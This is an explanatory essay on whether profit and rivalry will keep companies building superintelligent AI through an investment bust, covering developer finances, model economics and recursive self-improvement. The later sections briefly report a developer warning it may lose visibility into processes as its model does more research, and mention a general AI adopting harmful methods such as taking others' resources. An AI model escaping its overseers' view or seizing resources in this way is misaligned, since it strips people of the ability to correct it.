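# Incentives to build superintelligent AI, and whether an investment bust would stop it

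## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers on AI argue that companies, investors and governments stand to gain so much from more capable AI that some of them will keep trying to build superintelligence until one succeeds. They argue that a financial crash would delay the effort but not end it.

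Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are at the centre of the effort. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of compute, or processing power, so the boom has mostly been in capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, here chips and data centres. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. Investors have lately become less sure of the return. The seven technology companies that had led the American stock market lost more than $4 trillion in value within about six weeks in autumn 2026, according to AFP calculations in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall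 Street?* (2026).

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. **Each step towards more capable AI pays.** A developer with a better model earns more, or raises money more easily, than it could with the old one.
2. **The reward leads on to superintelligence.** It does not run out at useful products such as coding assistants, so a company that follows the money keeps going past them.
3. **Rivalry keeps companies and states from stopping alone.** Whoever pauses leaves the prize to a competitor who carries on.
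4. **A bust removes money but not the knowledge, the equipment or the motive.** Researchers still know how to train the models, the chips still run, and the prize is as large as it was.
5. **Superintelligence is possible.** Some method exists that people could find, at a cost that somebody could meet.

The conclusion is that investment busts delay the effort to build superintelligence but do not end it. People often go further and claim that somebody will eventually succeed, which depends much more on the premise that superintelligence is possible. Alchemists, for example, had a strong motive and many rivals, but failed to make gold despite trying for centuries.

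The word "until" rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose each year of serious effort has a 5% chance of success, a number chosen only for illustration. The chance that nobody has succeeded after *n* years is then 0.95 to the power *n*, or about 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50. A bust that stopped all work for ten years would only push those dates back by ten years. Eventual success is no longer assured if the yearly chance falls to zero or shrinks fast enough, whether because the money never returns, governments ban the work, or the known methods lead nowhere.

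### Who argues it

The five premises combine claims that different people make separately. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors give a detailed account of what drives companies towards agentic superintelligence in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Agentic superintelligence means superintelligent systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals.

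The argument starts with profit. Frontier developers compete fiercely because the most capable systems will be worth a great deal commercially, and private capital now supplies the vast majority of investment in AI research and development. Bengio and his co-authors cite an estimate from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a net present value (all its future gains expressed as one sum today) on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars, roughly 1,800 times the $5.5 trillion in the forecasts above. They conclude that there is room for a lot more investment. Because the estimate is for human-level AI, extending the argument to superintelligence requires a separate premise, that the prospect of profit would lead developers to keep going past human level.

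Another incentive is rivalry, both between companies and between countries. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union each went to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage, although both could have lost everything. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and have a clear incentive to develop military uses for it.

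The last group of motives is psychological. People who build AI for a living have motives for believing that building it is right, including money, a wish to think well of themselves and a desire for power. Some judge the risks to be small. Others want the benefits as fast as possible in pursuit of a utopia, and a few would be content to see more intelligent machines replace humanity. A fall in share prices would not obviously change any of these beliefs, or a defence ministry's interest in staying ahead.

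Bengio and his co-authors describe these pressures to warn against them, and argue that global coordination is the only way out of such a race. In a strategic model from RAND, the American research institute, each player weighs the advantage of reaching advanced AI first against the dangers of accelerating. The modellers similarly found that incentives would keep favouring acceleration until the players had ways to coordinate, grounded in a shared knowledge of the global risks. So the claim that nobody stops alone does not rule out a coordinated stop.

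The blogger awestover makes a blunter version of the argument in *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an imagined dialogue between Bob and Alice. Bob says that people will not build ASI if it would kill them. Alice replies that several groups want it: AI companies, whose stated goal is to surpass human abilities; large technology firms, which expect to make money; researchers, who gain status as well as pay; and governments, which want growth and military strength. She adds that people would treat most signs of danger as a reason to go faster, so that the right side builds it first.

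The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to keep advancing even if there is a crash. In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, he recounts that a friend asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he answered "Not much". He accepts that there may be a bubble, that one or more of the major AI companies might go bankrupt, and that economic and political circumstances would change the exact speed of progress. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, and he expects the foundation on which companies build AI models to keep growing too. Cowen is writing about AI in general, so his claim applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence is possible and the reward for building AI leads companies that far.

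Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* states the same idea more cautiously, and about human-level AI. A crash that scared off ordinary investors would probably delay current timetables, almost none of which allow for a slowdown in investment. But companies and investors with plenty of money and strong convictions could buy compute for a fraction of its original price and perhaps even speed up their own research. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes the investor Ruchir Sharma in *Foreign Affairs* as expecting damage that is "severe but not permanent", with AI advancing as the speculation fades. Others add that someone else might take over the work. In the scenario in Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a collapse reshapes the American AI sector and speeds China's rise.

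### What the terms mean

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. **Superintelligence** is AI that far surpasses the best of them. OpenAI instead defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A system could meet that definition and still fail at a good deal of intellectual work that pays little. Companies also choose their terms for their own reasons. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has begun to distance himself from the term AGI, while Meta prefers to call its goal "superintelligence". Two forecasts of "AGI" may therefore describe quite different systems.

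A **bubble** is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify, so nobody can be certain of one until afterwards. Because the term refers only to prices, a technology can work well and still have a bubble around it. The economist Paul Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that AI is a remarkable technology that may bring big economic gains, but the companies paying for it may not capture enough of those gains to cover their spending. Altman, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google have all acknowledged an AI bubble while staying optimistic about AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

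An **investment bust** is a sharp, lasting fall in the money going into a technology. A stock-market crash is a fall in the price at which investors sell shares to one another, so it does not directly reduce research budgets. It does make new money harder to raise, and it can turn into a bust if it lasts. But spending can also continue despite a crash. Shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 60% in 2022, according to Todd's *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), yet its customers went on to buy far more chips than before. Croucher notes that in November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and its shares fell 23% in the same week.

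An **AI winter** is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it both shrink. It can start without a stock market crash, as it did in the 1960s, when there were no AI shares. The American government was funding research on machine translation in the early 1960s, but in 1966 an expert committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The National Research Council, which had spent about $20 million on the work, ended its support, and the research came to a halt.

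The stall can also come first and cause the crash. Bengio told *The Guardian* that AI progress might run into an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution, and that a financial crash could follow because so many investors are counting on steady advances. Landymore reports that Bengio called this a minority scenario and thinks continued progress is more likely.

People often confuse three separate questions, which are whether AI shares are overpriced, whether a crash would slow research, and whether anyone will eventually build superintelligence. Someone can consistently answer yes to all three and expect a ruinous crash, a decade of slower research, and then superintelligence. Someone else might think the shares are fairly priced, because ordinary AI products will earn the money back, and doubt that anyone will ever build superintelligence. David Cahn, an early-stage investor with an obvious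 interest in the answer, stresses part of this distinction in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026). He writes that capex and AI "are not the same thing" and that AI's abilities are jumping upwards as the market falls.

A crash could delay superintelligence, because developers with less money train fewer and smaller models. It could also be evidence that superintelligence is further away, if prices fell because investors had learned something discouraging about the technology. It helps to distinguish the two, since a crash that began with, say, a jump in interest rates could reduce research funding without being much evidence about whether superintelligence is near.

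### Who pays whom

How much a crash would affect research depends on who pays for it. Customers pay the developers through subscriptions and fees for business use. Developers pay for compute, which they mostly rent from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build their own data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), and from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would still depend heavily on these suppliers even if they built more data centres of their own, according to the essay *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*. The hyperscalers and neoclouds pay the chip makers, above all Nvidia. Customers' payments do not cover all these costs, so lenders and shareholders make up the difference. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and said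 that it might still need to borrow, The Standard reports. Most American hyperscalers spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in, and debt increasingly fills the gap, according to European Central Bank findings cited by Croucher. Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with compute would reportedly require $100 billion of extra borrowing over four years, according to Transformer. Some of the money returns to the company that invested it. Nvidia, for example, has pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If lenders and shareholders pulled back, developers would have to order less compute, their suppliers would buy fewer chips, and some of the borrowers in between might fail. Developers would have to cut less if customers already covered more of the costs.

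## What a more capable model earns its developer

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its operating costs, including research. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. Revenue at both companies seems to grow faster after they release a model that customers like, as the first premise predicts. But the evidence covers only a few releases, and even a popular model can lose money if rivals match it soon enough.

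### How a model makes money

Developers earn money from a model mainly through usage fees, subscriptions and advertising. Usage fees are charges per token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by a company research firm, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. Having it read two million tokens of software and write 100,000 tokens of new code would therefore cost $10 before discounts. Individual subscriptions to Claude cost $20 to $200 a month, depending on usage. OpenAI began selling advertising in ChatGPT in 2026, and that business has reached a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times (2026) republished.

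Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 79%, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Usage fees can fall quickly because, although some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, others can cut their spending just by using Claude less, according to The Indian Express (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the previous three months. According to Sacra, companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

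A lead in quality is worth most while it is new, because the price of any fixed level of capability falls fast. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that having AI process a given amount of text, at a given level of performance, cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents by autumn 2026. By that estimate, the price halved a little more often than once every five months. A developer that kept selling the same model throughout would have had to cut its price by about 97% to stay competitive.

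That estimate is for the price of text, but customers want finished work. An AI agent, a program that carries out a job in many steps, might call the model dozens of times as it reads files, runs tests and checks its own output. If the price of text falls by 90% but the job takes ten times as much text, the customer pays the same as before. The price per task can therefore fall much more slowly than the price of text, and the bill can rise if customers hand over longer jobs. Morningstar's figure is a better guide to the price of work that models could already do in 2024 than to the price of the hardest work they can do today.

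Developers have cut their prices by uneven amounts. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, two months after OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, or roughly 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Its revenue still rose by almost half, because growth in usage far outweighed the price cuts. TechCentral.ie also cites Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, who thinks usage is growing fast enough for total spending on AI to hold up even if prices fell by 90%. For spending to hold steady after a cut that large, usage would have to rise tenfold.

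TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. This is consistent with the idea that new models earn developers more money, but customers tend to switch to the latest version when it appears, so new models would account for most of the revenue even if they were only slightly better. A better way to measure what the new models added would be to compare this revenue with what Anthropic would have earned had it kept selling the old ones, which nobody can observe directly.

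Vercel is a platform that sends software developers' requests to many AI models. In August 2026, open models, which anyone can download and modify, processed more than half of the text that Vercel handled, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem to be giving more work to cheap models while still paying a premium where quality matters most to them.

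### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, but they fell from 201% of revenue to 55% because revenue grew faster. Over the same period, its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, shrank from $2.14 billion to $693 million. Operating costs include research as well as serving customers, so sales came close to covering the development of Anthropic's next models.

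The company nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. Of this, $72.4 billion was a charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can take shares currently worth $1 billion instead of repayment. If the company then triples in value, those shares are worth $3 billion. Accounting rules require the company to record the additional $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid no cash.

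The charge therefore reflects a rise in what investors thought Anthropic was worth. If its valuation fell, instruments that had not yet converted would produce an accounting gain. The real cost falls on existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller share of the company. The blogger thezvi suggests treating the notes as if investors had already converted them, which means counting the extra shares and ignoring the loss.

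Reports conflict on whether Anthropic made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. The amended prospectus it filed on November 2 shows an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. It also shows an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Before the filing, a press report had put the adjusted margin at 11%.

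The adjusted figure leaves out employees' pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for a programme in which Anthropic matches charitable donations. Leaving out the donation charges makes some sense for judging whether models are profitable, since those charges have little to do with the cost of building a model. Leaving out pay in shares is harder to justify, because Anthropic would presumably have to offer its researchers more cash without it. If only the donation charges are left out, the profit is about $1.4 billion.

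Amounts in the following table are in billions of dollars. The compute costs for the first two quarters and both results for the first quarter are approximate because they were calculated from the published totals by subtraction or division.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
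| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 | +2.5 |

Anthropic's compute costs rose relative to its revenue in the third quarter, mainly because it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. Anthropic said demand exceeded its available compute. So a developer's revenue depends on how many chips it can get as well as how good its models are, and some of Anthropic's growth in 2026 must have come from adding capacity for customers who were already waiting.

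Anthropic's financial position looks better judged by its cash than by its net loss. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and at the end of September it still had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Thezvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. That seems fair for 2026 so far, but Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute in later years than its present revenue could pay for, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

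### What happened when OpenAI's new model disappointed

OpenAI is in a weaker position. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, a major supplier and investor. OpenAI's revenue has since risen well above that, but the Wall Street Journal reports that it still loses far more than Anthropic while earning less. It can afford these losses for a while because it ended the third quarter of 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

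OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and about the same at the end of November. One of the Journal's sources said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. Sales had surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2, got a more mixed reception, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal this was a large part of why sales stopped growing. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

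Press reports in September mistakenly put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors started from an August estimate of $40 billion and applied a method suited to Anthropic, which calculates its run rate differently. When OpenAI told them its revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to the $40 billion and got almost $70 billion. OpenAI's own method gave roughly $50 billion. If the 70% growth was also calculated with OpenAI's method, the correct starting point was about $29 billion.

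A separate $70 billion figure is genuine. In early October OpenAI gave investors a projection of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Reaching it would have taken 40% growth in three months. The stall in October and November therefore left OpenAI behind its own plans, but the apparent drop from $70 billion to $50 billion in September never happened.

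The stall is evidence that revenue follows model quality, but it is one case, and the explanation comes from unnamed sources. The Journal reported in late April that OpenAI had already missed internal revenue and user targets earlier in 2026, long before GPT-6.2 came out, so a missed target alone does not show that a weak model caused it. The run rate did not fall. Over two months, at least, customers reacted to a disappointing release by not spending more, and few seem to have left.

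Anthropic had a similar experience a few months earlier. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth sped up. Thezvi attributes this largely to Anthropic's models being less useful in practice than its rivals' for a time. By his account, customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's new model impressed them. He expected growth to recover after the release of Opus 5.5. But Anthropic also cut its prices and ran short of compute in the third quarter, and some people blame a seasonal lull for the slowdown.

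The two cases suggest that customers respond to how good a model is compared with the alternatives. If OpenAI improves its model and takes $10 billion of business from Anthropic, the industry's total revenue doesn't change. So a better model can earn its developer more than it adds to the industry's revenue, and every developer can have a good reason to train one even if the industry as a whole never earns its money back.

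### Why a developer might train a model at a loss

OpenAI's shortfall of about $12 billion a year is $1 billion a month, which gives a sense of what a well-received model might be worth. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after the cost of serving customers, until rivals match it. After that it earns nothing. The profit in billions of dollars is then

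profit = months of lead − 6

The developer breaks even if the lead lasts six months, makes $4 billion if it lasts ten, and loses $2 billion if it lasts four. Four months is a realistic lead because the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about that long on average, according to TechCentral.ie.

Training the next model can still be rational when the lead will last only four months. The developer has to compare the $2 billion loss with what it would lose by not training the model. Suppose that without a new model, customers would start moving to rivals with newer ones, and the developer would lose $500 million a month of existing business for eight months. Not training would cost it $4 billion, so training would leave it $2 billion better off, even though the model loses money when considered alone.

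The length of the lead is also uncertain. If it is equally likely to last four months or ten, the average is seven, and the developer can expect to make $1 billion. It might have a run of losses and still be right to continue, as an oil company can be right to drill when most of its wells are dry. The example is also too pessimistic because income does not usually drop to zero when a rival catches up. Some customers stay because switching is a nuisance, and what the researchers learned makes the next model easier to build.

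A better model can also help a developer raise money. If it increased the company's valuation from $900 billion to $1 trillion, selling new shares equal to 5% of the company would bring in $50 billion instead of $45 billion. The extra $5 billion would pay for most of another $6 billion model. But this gain depends on investors' confidence, so it could disappear in a crash even if customer demand didn't fall.

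Rising costs are the main threat to this reasoning. If the next model cost $12 billion and earned the same $1 billion a month, it would need a year's lead to break even. A developer can keep choosing the smaller of two losses only while somebody will finance them. In an investment bust, some developers would run out of money even if continuing made sense. The survivors might then make more profit on each model, because a lead would last longer with fewer rivals training new models. If the lead in the earlier example grew from four months to eight and customers kept spending, the $2 billion loss would become a $2 billion profit.

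### How large the prize could be

Developers can also justify losses now by pointing to what they might earn later. The largest published estimate in this debate is Stuart Russell's figure of about $10 quadrillion for the present value of human-level AI. At an interest rate of 5%, that equals $500 trillion a year forever, while the world currently produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. So the estimate is credible only if AI would make the world economy several times larger. It also counts the benefits to everybody, and developers would receive only part of those.

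A more modest calculation starts from wages. Workers receive roughly half of the world's output as pay, or more than $50 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of that work and developers charged a tenth of what the workers had cost, the developers' revenue would be about $500 billion a year. Both fractions are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each. But the calculation shows that developers do not need to automate most jobs, or build superintelligence, to have a very large business.

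Investors are already counting on about that much revenue. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. That is about ten to thirteen times its revenue in the year to September. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimates that the margin was about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. The research firm New Constructs, using its own assumptions, valued Anthropic at $150 billion, according to Business Today.

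Such estimates differ mostly over how much of the value developers can keep. When rivals offer similar models, competition drives prices down and customers get most of the benefit. The 97% fall in the price of fixed capability is an example. AI could do a lot of valuable work and still leave its developers with thin profits, which was Krugman's concern about the companies paying for the boom. Developers that believe this have a further reason to keep their lead, because they can charge much more than a model costs to run only if nobody else can match it.

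### Whether customers are getting their money's worth

This revenue depends on customers finding AI worth what they pay for it, and their spending suggests that many do. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with about 950 in the previous year. For every $100 that a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left.

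But spending is a poor measure of profit. A company might buy AI because its competitors have, or to find out what it can do, and cut back later if the results are disappointing. Anthropic also does not want some of the demand. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules or commercial terms.

The direct evidence of savings often concerns a single process. The consulting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, according to Sacra. But PwC includes Claude in the services it sells to clients, so it benefits from such stories. A faster process also does not necessarily raise profits. An insurer gains if it can then write more policies or employ fewer people, but it gains much less if its competitors have sped up too and customers expect a quicker answer.

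Software has a similar problem, and it matters more because coding tools are central to both developers' sales to businesses. Suppose that a new release takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for planning, testing and review. If AI triples the speed of writing code, the three weeks become one and the release takes eight weeks, so the company can put out only 25% more releases. It may not sell 25% more, since its customers may have no use for the additional features. To raise output much further, AI would also have to speed up the other seven weeks of work.

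If customers decide that using the models isn't raising their profits, they can cut their usage fees at short notice, while the developer's compute bills stay largely the same. If they decide instead that the models are useful but can't yet do the whole job, the most valuable thing a developer could sell them is a more capable model.

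## Whether profit calls for superintelligence or only for useful products

A company can make a lot of money from AI without building anything that surpasses people at everything. A law firm that buys a tool for reviewing contracts wants it to find every unusual clause, and gains nothing if the tool can also design a vaccine. By the rough estimate in the last section, developers could earn about $500 billion a year if their AI did a tenth of the world's paid work. The premise that profit will lead developers to build superintelligence therefore needs a separate argument.

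People offer two main arguments that developers have a profit motive to build superintelligence. One is that customers will pay more for AI that can do more of a job, which pushes developers towards general and independent systems. The other is that developers can outpace their rivals by using AI to design their next models, whether or not any customer wants superintelligence.

### Handing over whole jobs

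In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that the more tasks people can delegate to an AI system, the stronger their incentive to build it. He reasons that somebody who wants a machine to follow orders exactly has to work out the best method, put it into words, and say what to do in every situation that might come up, while a system that can solve problems in general needs only the goal. Thompson compares this to a lawyer who tells a mechanic that his car is making an odd noise, which takes much less effort than investigating the fault himself and dictating the repair.

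In the software release example from the last section, AI that tripled the speed of coding alone allowed only 25% more releases. If it also tripled the speed of planning, testing and review, the company could make three times as many releases. So a customer who already has a good coding tool may get far more from a more general AI that can do the rest of the job than from a better coding tool.

Long jobs also require very reliable AI. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time, and somebody will have to check all its work. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore determine whether a customer can hand over the job at all.

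But delegation is a stronger reason to build AGI than to build superintelligence. Once AI can do a bookkeeper's job equally well at a fraction of the cost, the employer has already made most of the possible saving, and a smarter AI can't improve an invoice that is already correct. Going far beyond human ability pays where better answers are worth more, as in drug discovery or chip design, and where customers make money by outperforming rivals, as in share trading. If a trading firm's competitor has AI slightly better than the best human trader, the firm will want something better still, and that demand has no obvious limit.

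Generality also has drawbacks. Thompson notes that an AI free to choose its own methods may adopt harmful ones, such as taking other people's resources. Some customers would pay less for such a system or insist on a more limited one. His paper is mainly about how a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare would treat people, so he assumes there is demand for general AI and doesn't estimate its size.

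### Using AI to build the next model

When AI systems design, build and train their own successors, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the company's progress towards it, from staff who wrote all their own code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves.

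Thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus closely and came away thinking that closing the loop is the core business plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it. Anthropic says in the filing that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development", according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It also warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. OpenAI has a similar aim with a date attached. It says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

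Improving models faster is commercially attractive because it lengthens a developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose two developers start level and one begins to improve its models twice as fast. After a year it has made two years' progress at the old pace, and its rival needs another year to match the leader's current model. In the last section's example, a model cost $6 billion and earned $1 billion a month until rivals matched it, so a twelve-month lead would bring a profit of $6 billion.

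The advantage disappears if everybody speeds up. A lead that would have lasted eight months against a rival working at the old pace lasts only four if the rival has also doubled its pace, and in this example a $2 billion profit becomes a $2 billion loss. But a developer that didn't automate its research would fall behind, so progress towards superintelligence would speed up even if nobody earned more from it.

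This argument is stronger than the one about delegation, because a developer could automate its research just to make better coding assistants and still end up with systems that surpass its own researchers.

### Whether automated research pays yet

Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. These figures show that the engineers use Claude heavily, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the research is going, because a lot of the extra code could be unnecessary.

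Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be poor at judging which contributions mattered. The rise is probably too large for rating errors alone to explain, but Claude's share of the work isn't necessarily its share of the progress.

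The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

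METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

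Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at making as much progress in one year as the company would have expected in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. In an August report, the company said the acceleration was less than twofold. Zinner writes that METR's researchers calculated it as 1.97 from a private version of the report, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

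So research at Anthropic has very probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. It is harder to tell whether this has made the company any money. Much of the measured gain comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released, which have earned nothing from customers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Chips that run Claude for Anthropic's researchers also can't serve customers, and Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter.

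The company does seem to think the speed-up is valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said it withheld the causes partly because they were "commercially sensitive". His other reason was that publishing them could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks. Both reasons assume that competitors could copy the method if they knew it, in which case the lead may not last.

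### What would make the acceleration self-sustaining

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when an acceleration in AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that AI is enough to keep progress speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. A developer can double its pace and still not meet this definition if it depends on hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

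In their model, this depends on how strongly each of three steps leads to the next:

1. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute.
2. The more capable model adds to the amount of research the developer can do.
3. The extra research finds further improvements to the algorithms.

The third step gets harder over time because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If research effort stayed constant, the rate of improvement would fall. AI therefore has to add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product:

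strength of the loop = (algorithmic improvement per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic improvement)

Each term compares percentage changes. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding staff or compute.

The first term is based on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, which means algorithms become three times as efficient. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch index. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

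They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised research effort by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would raise it a little less than twofold, but the loop needs a threefold increase to sustain itself. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but that the gain per point had been rising.

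That result could easily be wrong in either direction. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people are bad at judging. Employees told METR that Anthropic's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR found that the company's progress had only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. In their formula, that rate lowers the gain needed to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But if research effort has lately been growing much faster than threefold a year, the gain needed is higher than 15%. This is quite possible, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

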